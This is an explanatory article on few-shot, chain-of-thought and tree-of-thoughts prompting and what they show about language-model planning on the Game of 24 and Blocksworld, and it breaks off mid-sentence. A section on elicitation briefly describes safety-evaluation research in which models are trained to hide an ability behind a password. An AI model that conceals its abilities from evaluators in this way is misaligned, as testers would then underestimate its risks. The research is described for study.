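# Few-Shot, Chain-of-Thought and Tree-of-Thoughts Prompting in Evaluations of Planning and Reasoning

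## What are few-shot, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompting?

Few-shot, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompting are three ways of presenting a problem to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few-shot prompt shows the model a handful of solved examples before the question. A chain-of-thought prompt gets it to write out intermediate steps before the answer. In tree-of-thoughts prompting, an outside program calls the model many times, collects several possible next steps and drops the ones that look bad. All three methods leave the model itself unchanged and alter only the text around the question or the program that calls the model. Researchers introduced them between 2020 and 2023. They matter in testing because the same model can fail a planning problem asked one way and solve it when asked another way.

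### One token after another

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From everything written so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the prompt and y is an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

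The software can either choose the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

A model conditions each new token on all the earlier ones and cannot delete any of them. It can write that it has made a mistake and start over, but that uses more tokens, and a prompt for only the final answer leaves no room for it.

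The Game of 24, a puzzle used throughout this literature, shows how an early mistake can make a solution unreachable. The player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must use each once to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts 4! × 4³ = 1,536 combinations, multiplying the orderings of the four numbers by the ways to fill the three gaps between them with operators. Including the different placements of brackets multiplies that by five. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). If a model starts with 4 + 9 = 13, it is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. The step doesn't look wrong, but the model can't solve the puzzle unless it goes back and changes it.

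### Direct, zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The plainest method is direct prompting: the question goes in and the answer comes out, with no steps between them. Some papers call it input-output or I/O prompting. It can come with or without examples, and the vocabulary for that goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that presented the model GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved example. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt contains k of them. In symbols, with "∼" for "drawn from":

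Zero-shot: y ∼ p(y | x)

Few-shot: y ∼ p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

For GPT-3, k was usually between 10 and 100 because that was how many examples fit in the model's 2,048-token context window. Later studies of reasoning often use two to eight examples.

The word "learners" in the GPT-3 paper's title can be misleading. Fine-tuning, the older way of fitting a model to a task, continues the model's training and changes its weights. A few-shot prompt does not change the weights, as Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, and its effect ends with the prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

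Examples show the model what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because, without examples, the expected format can be unclear. A person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for instance, would have to guess which columns to include. Similarly, a model given the Game of 24 without an example may return an equation or a paragraph describing it, and a grading program written for equations may well mark the paragraph wrong.

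### Writing the steps down

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made one change to the few-shot prompt. Each example had been a pair, a question and its answer. They made it a triple, with a worked solution in the middle. In their best-known example a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first works out that two cans hold six balls and that five and six make eleven. A model that continues the pattern writes steps of its own before it answers the new question. With z for the steps:

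z, y ∼ p(z, y | x₁, z₁, y₁, …, xₖ, zₖ, yₖ, x)

This probability is the product of p(z | …) for the steps and p(y | …, z) for the answer given the steps. When the model generates the answer, it conditions on the steps it has written.

Here is the Game of 24 under both kinds of prompt, each with one solved example. The chain lists the leftover numbers after every step, as the prompts in *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) do.

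| | Direct prompt | Chain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example | Input: 1 2 3 4. Answer: (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24 | Input: 1 2 3 4. Steps: 1 + 3 = 4 (left: 2 4 4); 2 + 4 = 6 (left: 4 6); 4 × 6 = 24 (left: 24). Answer: (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24 |
| New problem | Input: 4 9 10 13. Answer: | Input: 4 9 10 13. Steps: |
| A correct continuation | (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24 | 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6 9 13); 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 6); 6 × 4 = 24 (left: 24). Answer: (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24 |

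With the direct prompt, the model commits to the form of its solution when it writes the first bracket and number, before it has had any space to work the solution out. With the chain prompt, the model writes one operation per line, along with the leftover numbers to use in the next line. It is still committed to its early steps, so a chain that begins with 4 + 9 = 13 is as stuck as a direct answer would be, although its steps are easier to follow.

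One possible explanation for why the steps help is that they give the model more computation, since every extra token means another run of the network. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots instead of the steps. They also tried putting the steps after the answer. Neither variant did much better than the ordinary prompt, so on word problems with the models of 2022, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer seem to have mattered. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network reasons in any deeper sense, and they warn that a chain can be wrong and still end in the right answer.

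A model can also produce a chain without seeing one. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged across arithmetic, logic and common-sense questions. Their procedure takes two calls. The first adds the trigger sentence t to the question and collects the steps. The second feeds everything back with a closing phrase a, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and collects the answer:

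z ∼ p(z | x, t), then y ∼ p(y | x, t, z, a)

The second call makes up for the missing examples, which would have shown the model how to give its final answer in a form that a grader can read.

Using solved examples and using reasoning steps are therefore separate choices, and prompts exist with either, both or neither. When a study compares "few-shot" with "chain-of-thought" prompting, both prompts may well contain solved examples and differ in whether those examples show their working.

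### Many chains, and trees

If one chain can go wrong by bad luck, an obvious remedy is to draw several. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled m chains independently for the same question, threw away the steps and took a majority vote over the final answers:

zᵢ, yᵢ ∼ p(z, y | prompt, x) for i = 1, …, m

ŷ = the answer a with the largest count Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = a]

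The bracket counts 1 when the i-th answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used m = 40. Self-consistency assumes that correct chains reach the same answer, even by different reasoning, while wrong chains reach different answers. Suppose four of ten chains are right and the six wrong ones give four different answers, none more than twice. The vote then picks the right answer, even though most of the chains are wrong. If all six wrong chains give the same answer, the vote picks that answer instead.

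Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own output, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to good and bad solutions. They took this as a sign that the models could not tell the two apart very well, which is a reason for caution about methods that rely on a model to judge its own work.

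Voting requires answers that a program can match, so Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The Game of 24 does not quite fit, because a program that compares strings will count (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) as different answers, though both are correct. Plans present the same problem, since two different plans can both reach the goal. An evaluator can solve this by defining when two answers agree, though that takes some thought for each task.

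Best of k is a more generous measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that is right one time in ten reaches 65% with ten tries. This figure assumes a perfect checker that picks out the right answer. Self-consistency doesn't require a checker, so the two results should not be reported in the same column without a warning.

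Tree-of-thoughts prompting evaluates solutions while they are still unfinished. A program has the model propose several next steps and judge where each one leads, then continues only from the most promising. For example, the search can abandon 4 + 9 = 13 after one line and continue from 10 − 4 = 6. Some authors use the same name for a single prompt that tells the model to consider several branches by itself. "Single-prompt tree" is a clearer name for that, since no program outside the model runs the search or enforces the branching.

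### What counts as a planning problem

The Game of 24 is a small sequential decision problem, a task in which each action changes the situation in which the next one is chosen. Classical planning is the most clearly defined version. A state describes the world at one moment, and an action leads from one state to another. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Given an initial state, the planner has to find a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

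Researchers write such problems in a formal language called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes three parts of a PDDL specification. The domain lists the actions and the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, and it stays the same from problem to problem. The initial state lists the predicates that are true at the start. The goal is a condition on predicates, such as block A being on block B.

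Their main domain is Blocksworld, a staple of planning competitions, in which a hand moves one block at a time. Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions do it:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
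| Put C down | The hand holds C | A, B and C are on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, nothing is on C | B is on C; A is on the table |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B is on C |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | A is on B and B is on C |

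A program can check this plan one action at a time, as a reader would with the table. It stores the current state, reads the next action and looks up the preconditions. If any precondition is false, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it applies the effects and moves on. After the last action, it compares the state with the goal. Stechly and colleagues translate the model's English into PDDL and run these checks with an existing validator called VAL. The translation is a weakness, since an error there would count against the model.

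A plan can thus fail in two ways. It can include an illegal move, such as picking up A while C is on top of it. It can also use only legal moves but not reach the goal. For example, a plan that puts C on the table, stacks A on B and stops there fails because B is not on C. The second mistake is more tempting because it achieves half of the goal quickly, but A then has to come off again before B can move.

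Checking a plan takes one pass through it, however hard it was to find, and requires no judgment from a person or second model. Any valid plan passes, including one with unnecessary steps. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works. Stechly and colleagues note that the resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, and for the three blocks above it consists of the six actions listed in the table. They chose planning partly because a program can generate new problems of any size, whereas fixed sets of school mathematics questions may have leaked into a model's training data.

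The prompting methods apply directly to the blocks problem. A direct prompt describes the blocks in English and asks for the plan. An n-shot prompt puts n solved problems before the new one. One of Stechly and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompts annotates each action with the state before it, the reason it is allowed and the resulting state, like the table above but in prose.

### Elicitation, and why a failure proves little

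Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and the procedure an evaluation uses to do this is its elicitation method. Prompts are only one part of that method. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also lists access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, programs that guide a model through repeated attempts, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute warns that testers who skip elicitation may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

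S(M, E) is the share of problems that model M solves under method E. M's score can't be measured without some E, even if only a default one. Small details of E can matter. Kojima and colleagues report that one model's zero-shot score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 12.7% to 54.3% when they changed the phrase that asked for the answer. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower score probably reflects answers in a form the grader could not use more than what the model knew.

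From this comes an asymmetry. If a model solves a problem under some method, it can solve it under that method, and the matter is settled. If it fails, another method might have worked. The best score over all the methods tried is a floor under the model's ability:

ability(M) ≥ the largest S(M, E) among the methods tried

Wei and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own results in 2022, writing that standard prompting gives "only a lower bound" on what models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the argument to safety testing, where a developer may want to cite a model's failure on a test as evidence that it is harmless. They argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited all of a model's abilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the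 buffer overflow flaws in a security benchmark, then 71% in a single attempt after other researchers built a better program around it. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on testing elicitation techniques, notes that people have found hidden abilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". To avoid this uncertainty in their experiments, the researchers train models to hide an ability behind a password, so they know what a good technique should recover.

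The argument has limits. A lucky guess doesn't establish a minimum level of ability, which matters for yes-or-no questions but hardly at all for six-step plans. A score may also reflect something other than the model's ability. A program could try every possible expression in the Game of 24 and use the model only to read out the winner, so a perfect score would reflect what the program can do. Stechly and colleagues raise a similar worry about chain-of-thought prompts, where a person may have to write so much of the procedure into the examples that little remains for the model to do. This matters a great deal for claims about the model by itself, but it may not matter for a safety tester, since an attacker can use the program and the examples too.

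Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence of inability on its own. They do not take the lower-bound argument so far that it could excuse any failure. A failure that persists through many different and serious attempts should still be some evidence of inability, though how much depends on how good the attempts were.

For planning and reasoning tests, this leaves open how much S(M, E) changes for a fixed model when only the method changes, and whether it changes by the same amount for every model. If a better method added ten points to every score, the ranking of models would stay the same, and the choice of method would matter only to people who care about absolute scores. But model A may score above model B with few-shot prompts and below it with tree search. When there is such a rank reversal, we can say which model plans better only for a given method.

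## Do worked examples and chains of thought help models plan?

Language models did badly when researchers first gave them classical planning problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. Each prompt described the rules in English and showed one solved problem. The original GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600, and a version trained to follow instructions solved 41. Neither solved any problem with five blocks. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

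In a later version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues added GPT-4 and compared several prompts. They ran GPT-4 on the original problems and on a disguised set, in which "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The disguise doesn't change the logic, so it makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
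| Rules only | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Rules and one solved example | 206 of 600 | 26 of 600 |
| Rules and one example with a chain of thought | 214 of 600 | 54 of 600 |

The prompt hardly mattered on the ordinary problems, where the best prompt solved only eight more of the 600 than the worst. On the disguised problems, GPT-4 solved almost none without an example. Chain of thought doubled the score achieved with a plain example, but only to 9%, which is still poor. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes came from pattern matching, because changing the names shouldn't affect reasoning.

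Their second piece of evidence came from the instruction-following GPT-3. When they took the problems it had solved and put a different example in the prompt, accuracy dropped sharply. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if a model solves some problems partly by luck, almost any change to the prompt will lower its score on those problems.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from the same group, tests the parts of planning separately, with eight kinds of test. GPT-4 did poorly on two that test abilities a model needs in order to learn from a worked plan. In one, GPT-4 had to give the state that would result from a list of legal actions, and it was right 191 times in 600. In the other, it saw a plan that followed a fixed routine, such as adding one block after another to a tower, and had to solve a new problem that the same routine would solve. It solved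 141 of 500.

The results above come from older models. Reasoning models now solve much larger Blocksworld problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes their method as a search inside the chain of thought. However, in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) still found that 58.3% of the invalid plans in their tests broke a rule at the first action.

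### A ladder of prompts

GPT-4 may have scored poorly in early tests because nobody had explained to it how to solve the problems. Stechly and colleagues tested this with a series of chain-of-thought prompts, each giving more specific help than the last but applying to fewer problems.

The most general prompt is "let's think step by step", which fits any question. The next, called a progression proof, annotates every action with its states and a justification. A program can write such annotations for any planning domain. The third prompt gives a method that works on every Blocksworld problem, which is to take all the towers apart and then rebuild. The fourth, the stacking prompt, covers only problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The fifth covers only towers in alphabetical order.

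The researchers first tested each prompt on the whole range of problems it was meant for, and chains of thought made little difference except on the narrowest ranges. They then compared the prompts on 261 table-to-stack problems, an easy class that the stacking prompt describes. The towers had 3 to 20 blocks, and the VAL program checked every plan. To solve one of these problems, a planner only has to find the bottom block in the goal and add the others in order. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, one to pick up and one to stack each block above the bottom one.

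| Prompt | Solved examples | Reasoning shown | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | None | 3.8% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | None | "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% |
| General examples | Any Blocksworld problem | None | 6.1% |
| Progression proof | Any Blocksworld problem | The state before and after each action | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | Any Blocksworld problem | Take everything apart, then rebuild | 51.3% |
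| Stacking examples | Table-to-stack problems | None | 8.8% |
| Stacking prompt | Table-to-stack problems | Find the bottom block, then build up | 59.3% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the number of problems solved by about three out of 261. Plain examples added little more, even when they came from the right class of problem.

The progression proof gained surprisingly little, less than a point over the general examples, even though it makes the model write at length and spell out the state after every action. This is probably because it explains why each action is legal but not why it is a good choice. Picking up any clear block from the table is legal at the start of a stacking problem, so a model can justify every move this way and still build the wrong tower. The universal algorithm, shown on the same examples, specifies which block to move next and why, and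 accuracy rose by 44 points.

Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt kept anything close to the full improvement. That does not fit GPT-4's results, since the universal algorithm came within eight points of the stacking prompt. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose ranking changed from prompt to prompt. GPT-4 applied the rebuilding half of the universal algorithm to problems that needed no dismantling, which is a modest kind of generalisation. But those problems are the easy class, and the same prompt helped little on Blocksworld problems in general, where the towers have to be dismantled first.

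### Taller towers

The examples in the stacking prompt have two and three blocks, with plans of two and four actions. The test problems go up to 20 blocks and 38 actions. A person who understood the procedure would only need more time for the taller towers. But GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, with every prompt, and chains of thought helped only on towers of a few blocks. An average such as 59.3% therefore combines high accuracy on short towers with low accuracy on tall ones.

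Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 was matching patterns and had not learned an algorithm. For instance, an example in the stacking prompt puts A on C and B on A, and one test problem asks for A on B and C on A. GPT-4's reasoning repeats the example almost sentence by sentence with the letters exchanged, including the remark that it is double-checking the goal. The plan is valid, but substituting letters correctly would also produce it, and the prompt has no ten-block example to adapt this way for ten-block problems.

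However, a drop in accuracy on longer plans doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to learn the procedure. Suppose a model knows the procedure perfectly but makes a mistake on 2% of its actions. If the mistakes are independent, it completes a four-action plan 0.98⁴ = 92% of the time and a 38-action plan 0.98³⁸ = 46% of the time.

Self-consistency should help with random slips, and Stechly and colleagues also tested it. They sampled five plans for each table-to-stack problem from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and took the most common one. Accuracy mostly fell. Most problems produced five different plans, so the vote amounted to a random pick. They blame the large number of possible plans, but a table-to-stack problem has only one plan without wasted moves, so correct chains would normally have agreed. On most problems, these two models made errors too often for a vote to remove them.

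### Coins, letters and sums

To see whether Blocksworld was a special case, Stechly and colleagues made longer versions of three tasks from the chain-of-thought literature and tested GPT-4 Turbo on them. In the first, a coin starts heads up, each person on a list either flips it or doesn't, and the model has to work out whether it ends heads up. In the second, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a list. The third is arithmetic with nested brackets, in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9.

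| Task | Length | Direct prompt | "Let's think step by step" | Examples with chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 to 28 people | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letters | 1 to 20 words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Arithmetic | 1 to 29 operations | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting generalised well on coin-flip problems. The direct prompt scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With chains of thought in the examples, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps and stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. Stechly and colleagues point out that the task only requires counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd.

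Results on letter concatenation were similar to those on the towers. Chains of thought helped with short lists, but as the lists grew, accuracy fell back to that of the direct prompt. The long answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought changed the style of the output without teaching the model a method. However, careless copying would produce much the same errors.

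Prompts with incorrect chains of thought scored 96.8% on coin flips and 48.2% on last letters, only two or three points below prompts with correct ones. In the table, the instruction to think step by step does about as well alone as worked examples do on all three tasks. GPT-4 Turbo could apparently already count flips and join letters, and the prompt only had to get it to write down the steps. This supports the claim that it did not learn an algorithm from the examples, though these tasks did not require it to.

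The arithmetic task was meant to rule out accumulating errors as the cause of the models' failures. There are 118 calculations that combine two one-digit numbers and give a one-digit result. Stechly and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on all of them, and every model scored 100%. Yet the models failed on long expressions made up only of these calculations. They argue that if the models perform each step perfectly, errors in the steps can't be accumulating, so the models must not have learned the procedure.

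The argument has a gap, because solving 7 − 5 in the twentieth line of a chain also requires the model to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression without a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later tested models on a long series of easy steps. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when models answered without intermediate steps, even the accuracy of the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

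Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, and the more they planted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. So a model may do a step perfectly in isolation but badly late in a long sequence, especially after a first mistake. The 118 perfect sums do not rule this out. Stechly and colleagues established that chains of thought helped these models on short problems and that the benefit faded on long ones. It is harder to tell from their data whether the models lacked the procedure or failed to carry it through.

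### Hundreds of examples

Two or three examples give a model little to learn from, and by 2024 some models could read prompts long enough to hold hundreds. In the Google DeepMind study *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples step by step. Each example paired a problem with a plan and included no reasoning in between, so this is few-shot prompting on a large scale.

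The best number of examples varied by model and task. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from almost zero with one example to 43% with 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro started at 35%, reached 48% with 40 examples, and then levelled off or got worse. In Mini-Grid, where a robot has to fetch keys and cross rooms, every model improved as examples were added, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, more examples helped Gemini 1.5 Pro but made GPT-4 Turbo slightly worse. In trip planning and meeting scheduling, GPT-4 Turbo improved at first and then declined as more examples were added.

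Part of GPT-4 Turbo's rise from zero probably came from learning the rules of Blocksworld rather than learning to plan. PlanBench's prompts explain the actions, but Bohnet and colleagues' prompts did not, so a model had to recognise Blocksworld from its name and the notation, or work out the rules from the examples. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo the PlanBench prompts, which state the rules in English, it solved 49% of the three-block problems and 23% of the five-block ones with just one example. Some of those 200 examples may therefore have served to convey rules that a paragraph of instructions could have stated.

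Small changes in wording also affected results. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when the prompt asked for the plan "as plain text without formatting". It solved 30% of PlanBench's three-block problems in English and 60% in PDDL. In the earlier study, GPT-4 had done better in English, solving 206 problems with a one-example prompt, compared with 75 in PDDL.

Bohnet and colleagues say that their results on generalisation are positive, in contrast to those of Stechly and colleagues. With 70 examples of three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46.3% of new problems of that size and 36.3% of problems with eight or nine blocks. When the 70 examples had eight or nine blocks, it solved only 18.4% of the larger problems, about half as many. This fits poorly with a simple pattern-matching account, on which the examples most like the test should help most.

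The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because going from seven blocks to nine is a much smaller step than going from three to 20. Bohnet and colleagues saw a similar fall over a larger step, even with fine-tuning. A small Gemini model that they trained on thousands of plans for problems with three to seven blocks solved 96% of new problems in that range but 34% of those with 8 to 20 blocks.

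They also let a smaller model search, on the trip and meeting tasks. One method was a tree of thoughts. Another was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out several continuations and returns to the branches that turned out well. A third was debate, in which instances of the model discuss one another's answers. These are the scores on meeting scheduling:

| Examples in the prompt | Small model, tree of thoughts | Small model, Monte Carlo search | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no search | GPT-4 Turbo, no search |
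|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 33% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| 10 | 31% | 36% | 58% | 71% |

The small model with tree search beat GPT-4 Turbo by ten points when given one example. It fell 40 points behind with ten examples, because the extra examples helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot but barely helped the tree of thoughts. Debate, which is not a search method, did about as well as Monte Carlo search, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that considering several solutions may matter more than how a model considers them.

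It is hard to conclude much more from the comparison. These methods clearly helped the small model, which failed outright without them, but the results it is compared with come from different, larger models. The paper also identifies the small model as Gemma 2 27B in the main text but as Gemini 1.0M in the appendix. The trees were tiny, at most five steps deep with three options at each step.

### When a person writes the algorithm

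GPT-4's jump from 3.8% to 59.3% is evidence that it could follow a written procedure on short towers, but very little evidence that it could have found the procedure itself. The stacking prompt tells the model to find the block that rests on no other, leave it where it is, look up which block goes on top, and repeat. A table-to-stack problem leaves nothing else to work out. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. By that distinction, the 3.8% score measures both, while the 59.3% score measures mostly execution.

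Still, human authorship of the algorithm can't be the only objection, because people also wrote the search algorithms in conventional planners, and nobody denies that those programs plan. The difference is the range of problems the algorithm can solve. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved every test problem and accepts any domain written in PDDL, while the stacking prompt covers one class of problem and stops working after a few blocks. Somebody also has to recognise that class before choosing the prompt, and anyone who knows it well enough to write out the reasoning could write a short program that always solves it.

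Feedback from a plan checker is a different kind of help. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and used the checker VAL to report the error in each plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds. VAL supplies the rules and identifies the broken one but does not provide a fix, so GPT-4 still has to produce the new plan itself. The result is therefore better evidence of planning than the stacking prompt, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. When the names were disguised, the same feedback led to valid plans for 5 of 50 failed problems.

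Supplying an algorithm can also help show why a model fails. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, at about the same number of disks whether or not the prompt contained the solution algorithm. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that such models could write a short program for 15 disks, a problem that takes 32,767 moves. They evidently knew the algorithm already, so supplying it didn't help, and their difficulty was in writing out the moves. On the block towers, by contrast, supplying the procedure helped GPT-4 enormously when the towers were short, which suggests that it had lacked the procedure or had not used it unprompted. It still failed on tall towers with the procedure in the prompt, and may well have had trouble carrying it out.

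## How does a tree-of-thoughts search run?

With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 had to carry out the whole procedure by itself. In a tree-of-thoughts search, an ordinary program stores the partial solutions, chooses which ones to extend and decides when to stop. It calls the model only to suggest a next step, as the proposer, and to judge how promising a partial solution is, as the evaluator.

The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to contain everything the model needs for that task. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes this as a split between a search agent, which controls the whole search, and a stateless model, which helps at particular points.

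### Four choices

A designer first has to decide what counts as one thought. In the Game of 24 it is one arithmetic operation, and in a crossword it is one word. In Blocksworld it could be a single action or several related ones. A thought has to be short enough for the model to get it right fairly often, but long enough to be worth judging, and a single digit of an equation is too short to give the evaluator much to judge.

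The next choice is how to generate candidates. The program can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, or ask once for a list of options. Independent samples suit open-ended tasks such as planning a story, where samples are rarely identical. When there are only a few sensible moves, independent samples repeat one another and waste calls. In a list, the model generates each option with the earlier ones in context, so it can avoid repeating them. Sharon warns, though, that models asked for a list tend to give a few likely ideas, and that the list is often less varied than separate samples would be.

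The evaluator can then assign a value to each state separately or vote for the best state in a group. Voting is useful when quality is hard to score, as with story plans. However, a vote only compares the states in that group, so it can't rank them against states from another part of the tree.

The last choice is the search order. A breadth-first search extends all the states it has kept by one thought, then selects the best of the results:

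```
BREADTH-FIRST(problem, k, b, T)
  kept = [problem]
  repeat T times:
    candidates = each state in kept, extended by up to k thoughts
    score every candidate
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
  write out the answer from the best state in kept
```

Here k is the number of thoughts proposed for each state, b is the breadth, meaning the number of states kept, and T is the depth. A depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before trying another:

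```
DEPTH-FIRST(state, t)
  if t = T:
    record the answer from state and return
  for each of up to k thoughts, most promising first:
    new = state + thought
    if score(new) > threshold:
      DEPTH-FIRST(new, t + 1)
```

The depth-first version uses a threshold instead of a breadth limit and abandons any state that scores at or below it. The search starts with only the problem, at step t = 0.

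### The Game of 24, level by level

Princeton NLP, the research group that introduced the method in 2023, released code for the Game of 24. The code prompts a language model to propose a list of next steps and to judge each resulting state three times, then keeps the best five states. Each judgement is "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers look able to make 24. The code converts these words to numbers, for example 2, 1 and 0, and adds up the three judgements to score the state.

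In this example, the model starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13 again and proposes eight possible first steps. The proposals and judgements in this table are invented for illustration, but the last column gives the true answer, which the program doesn't have access to.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Three judgements | Score | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 4 10 | sure, sure, sure | 6 | Yes |
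| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 9 13 | sure, maybe, sure | 5 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 4 9 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | Yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4 13 19 | maybe, sure, maybe | 4 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 10 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | No |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4 9 23 | maybe, impossible, maybe | 2 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 13 13 | impossible, maybe, impossible | 1 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10 13 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | No |

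The program keeps the first five states and drops the other three, including 4 + 9 = 13, the opening that would have made a chain of thought fail. The evaluator also makes a mistake, because one of the states kept is 5, 10 and 13, which can't make 24. This does little harm because the other four are good.

At the second level, the program asks for next steps from each of the five states. If it gets eight from each, it has 40 candidates to judge. From 6, 9 and 13, the step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. The other three good states lead to the same pair, by 10 − 4, 9 − 3 and 19 − 13. These four candidates get top scores and fill four of the five places. The fifth goes to the best of the rest, perhaps 9 and 12, which can't make 24. The program drops every candidate that came from 5, 10 and 13.

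At the third level, the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24. A final call to the model combines the steps into one equation, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24, and a program can check the arithmetic.

Four of the five places held the same two numbers, so the search was much less varied than a breadth of five suggests. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates as an open problem for these methods. Detecting them is easy in the Game of 24, where a program can compare the numbers left, but hard when two differently worded paragraphs express the same idea.

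The calls add up as follows, assuming four proposals for each pair of numbers at the third level:

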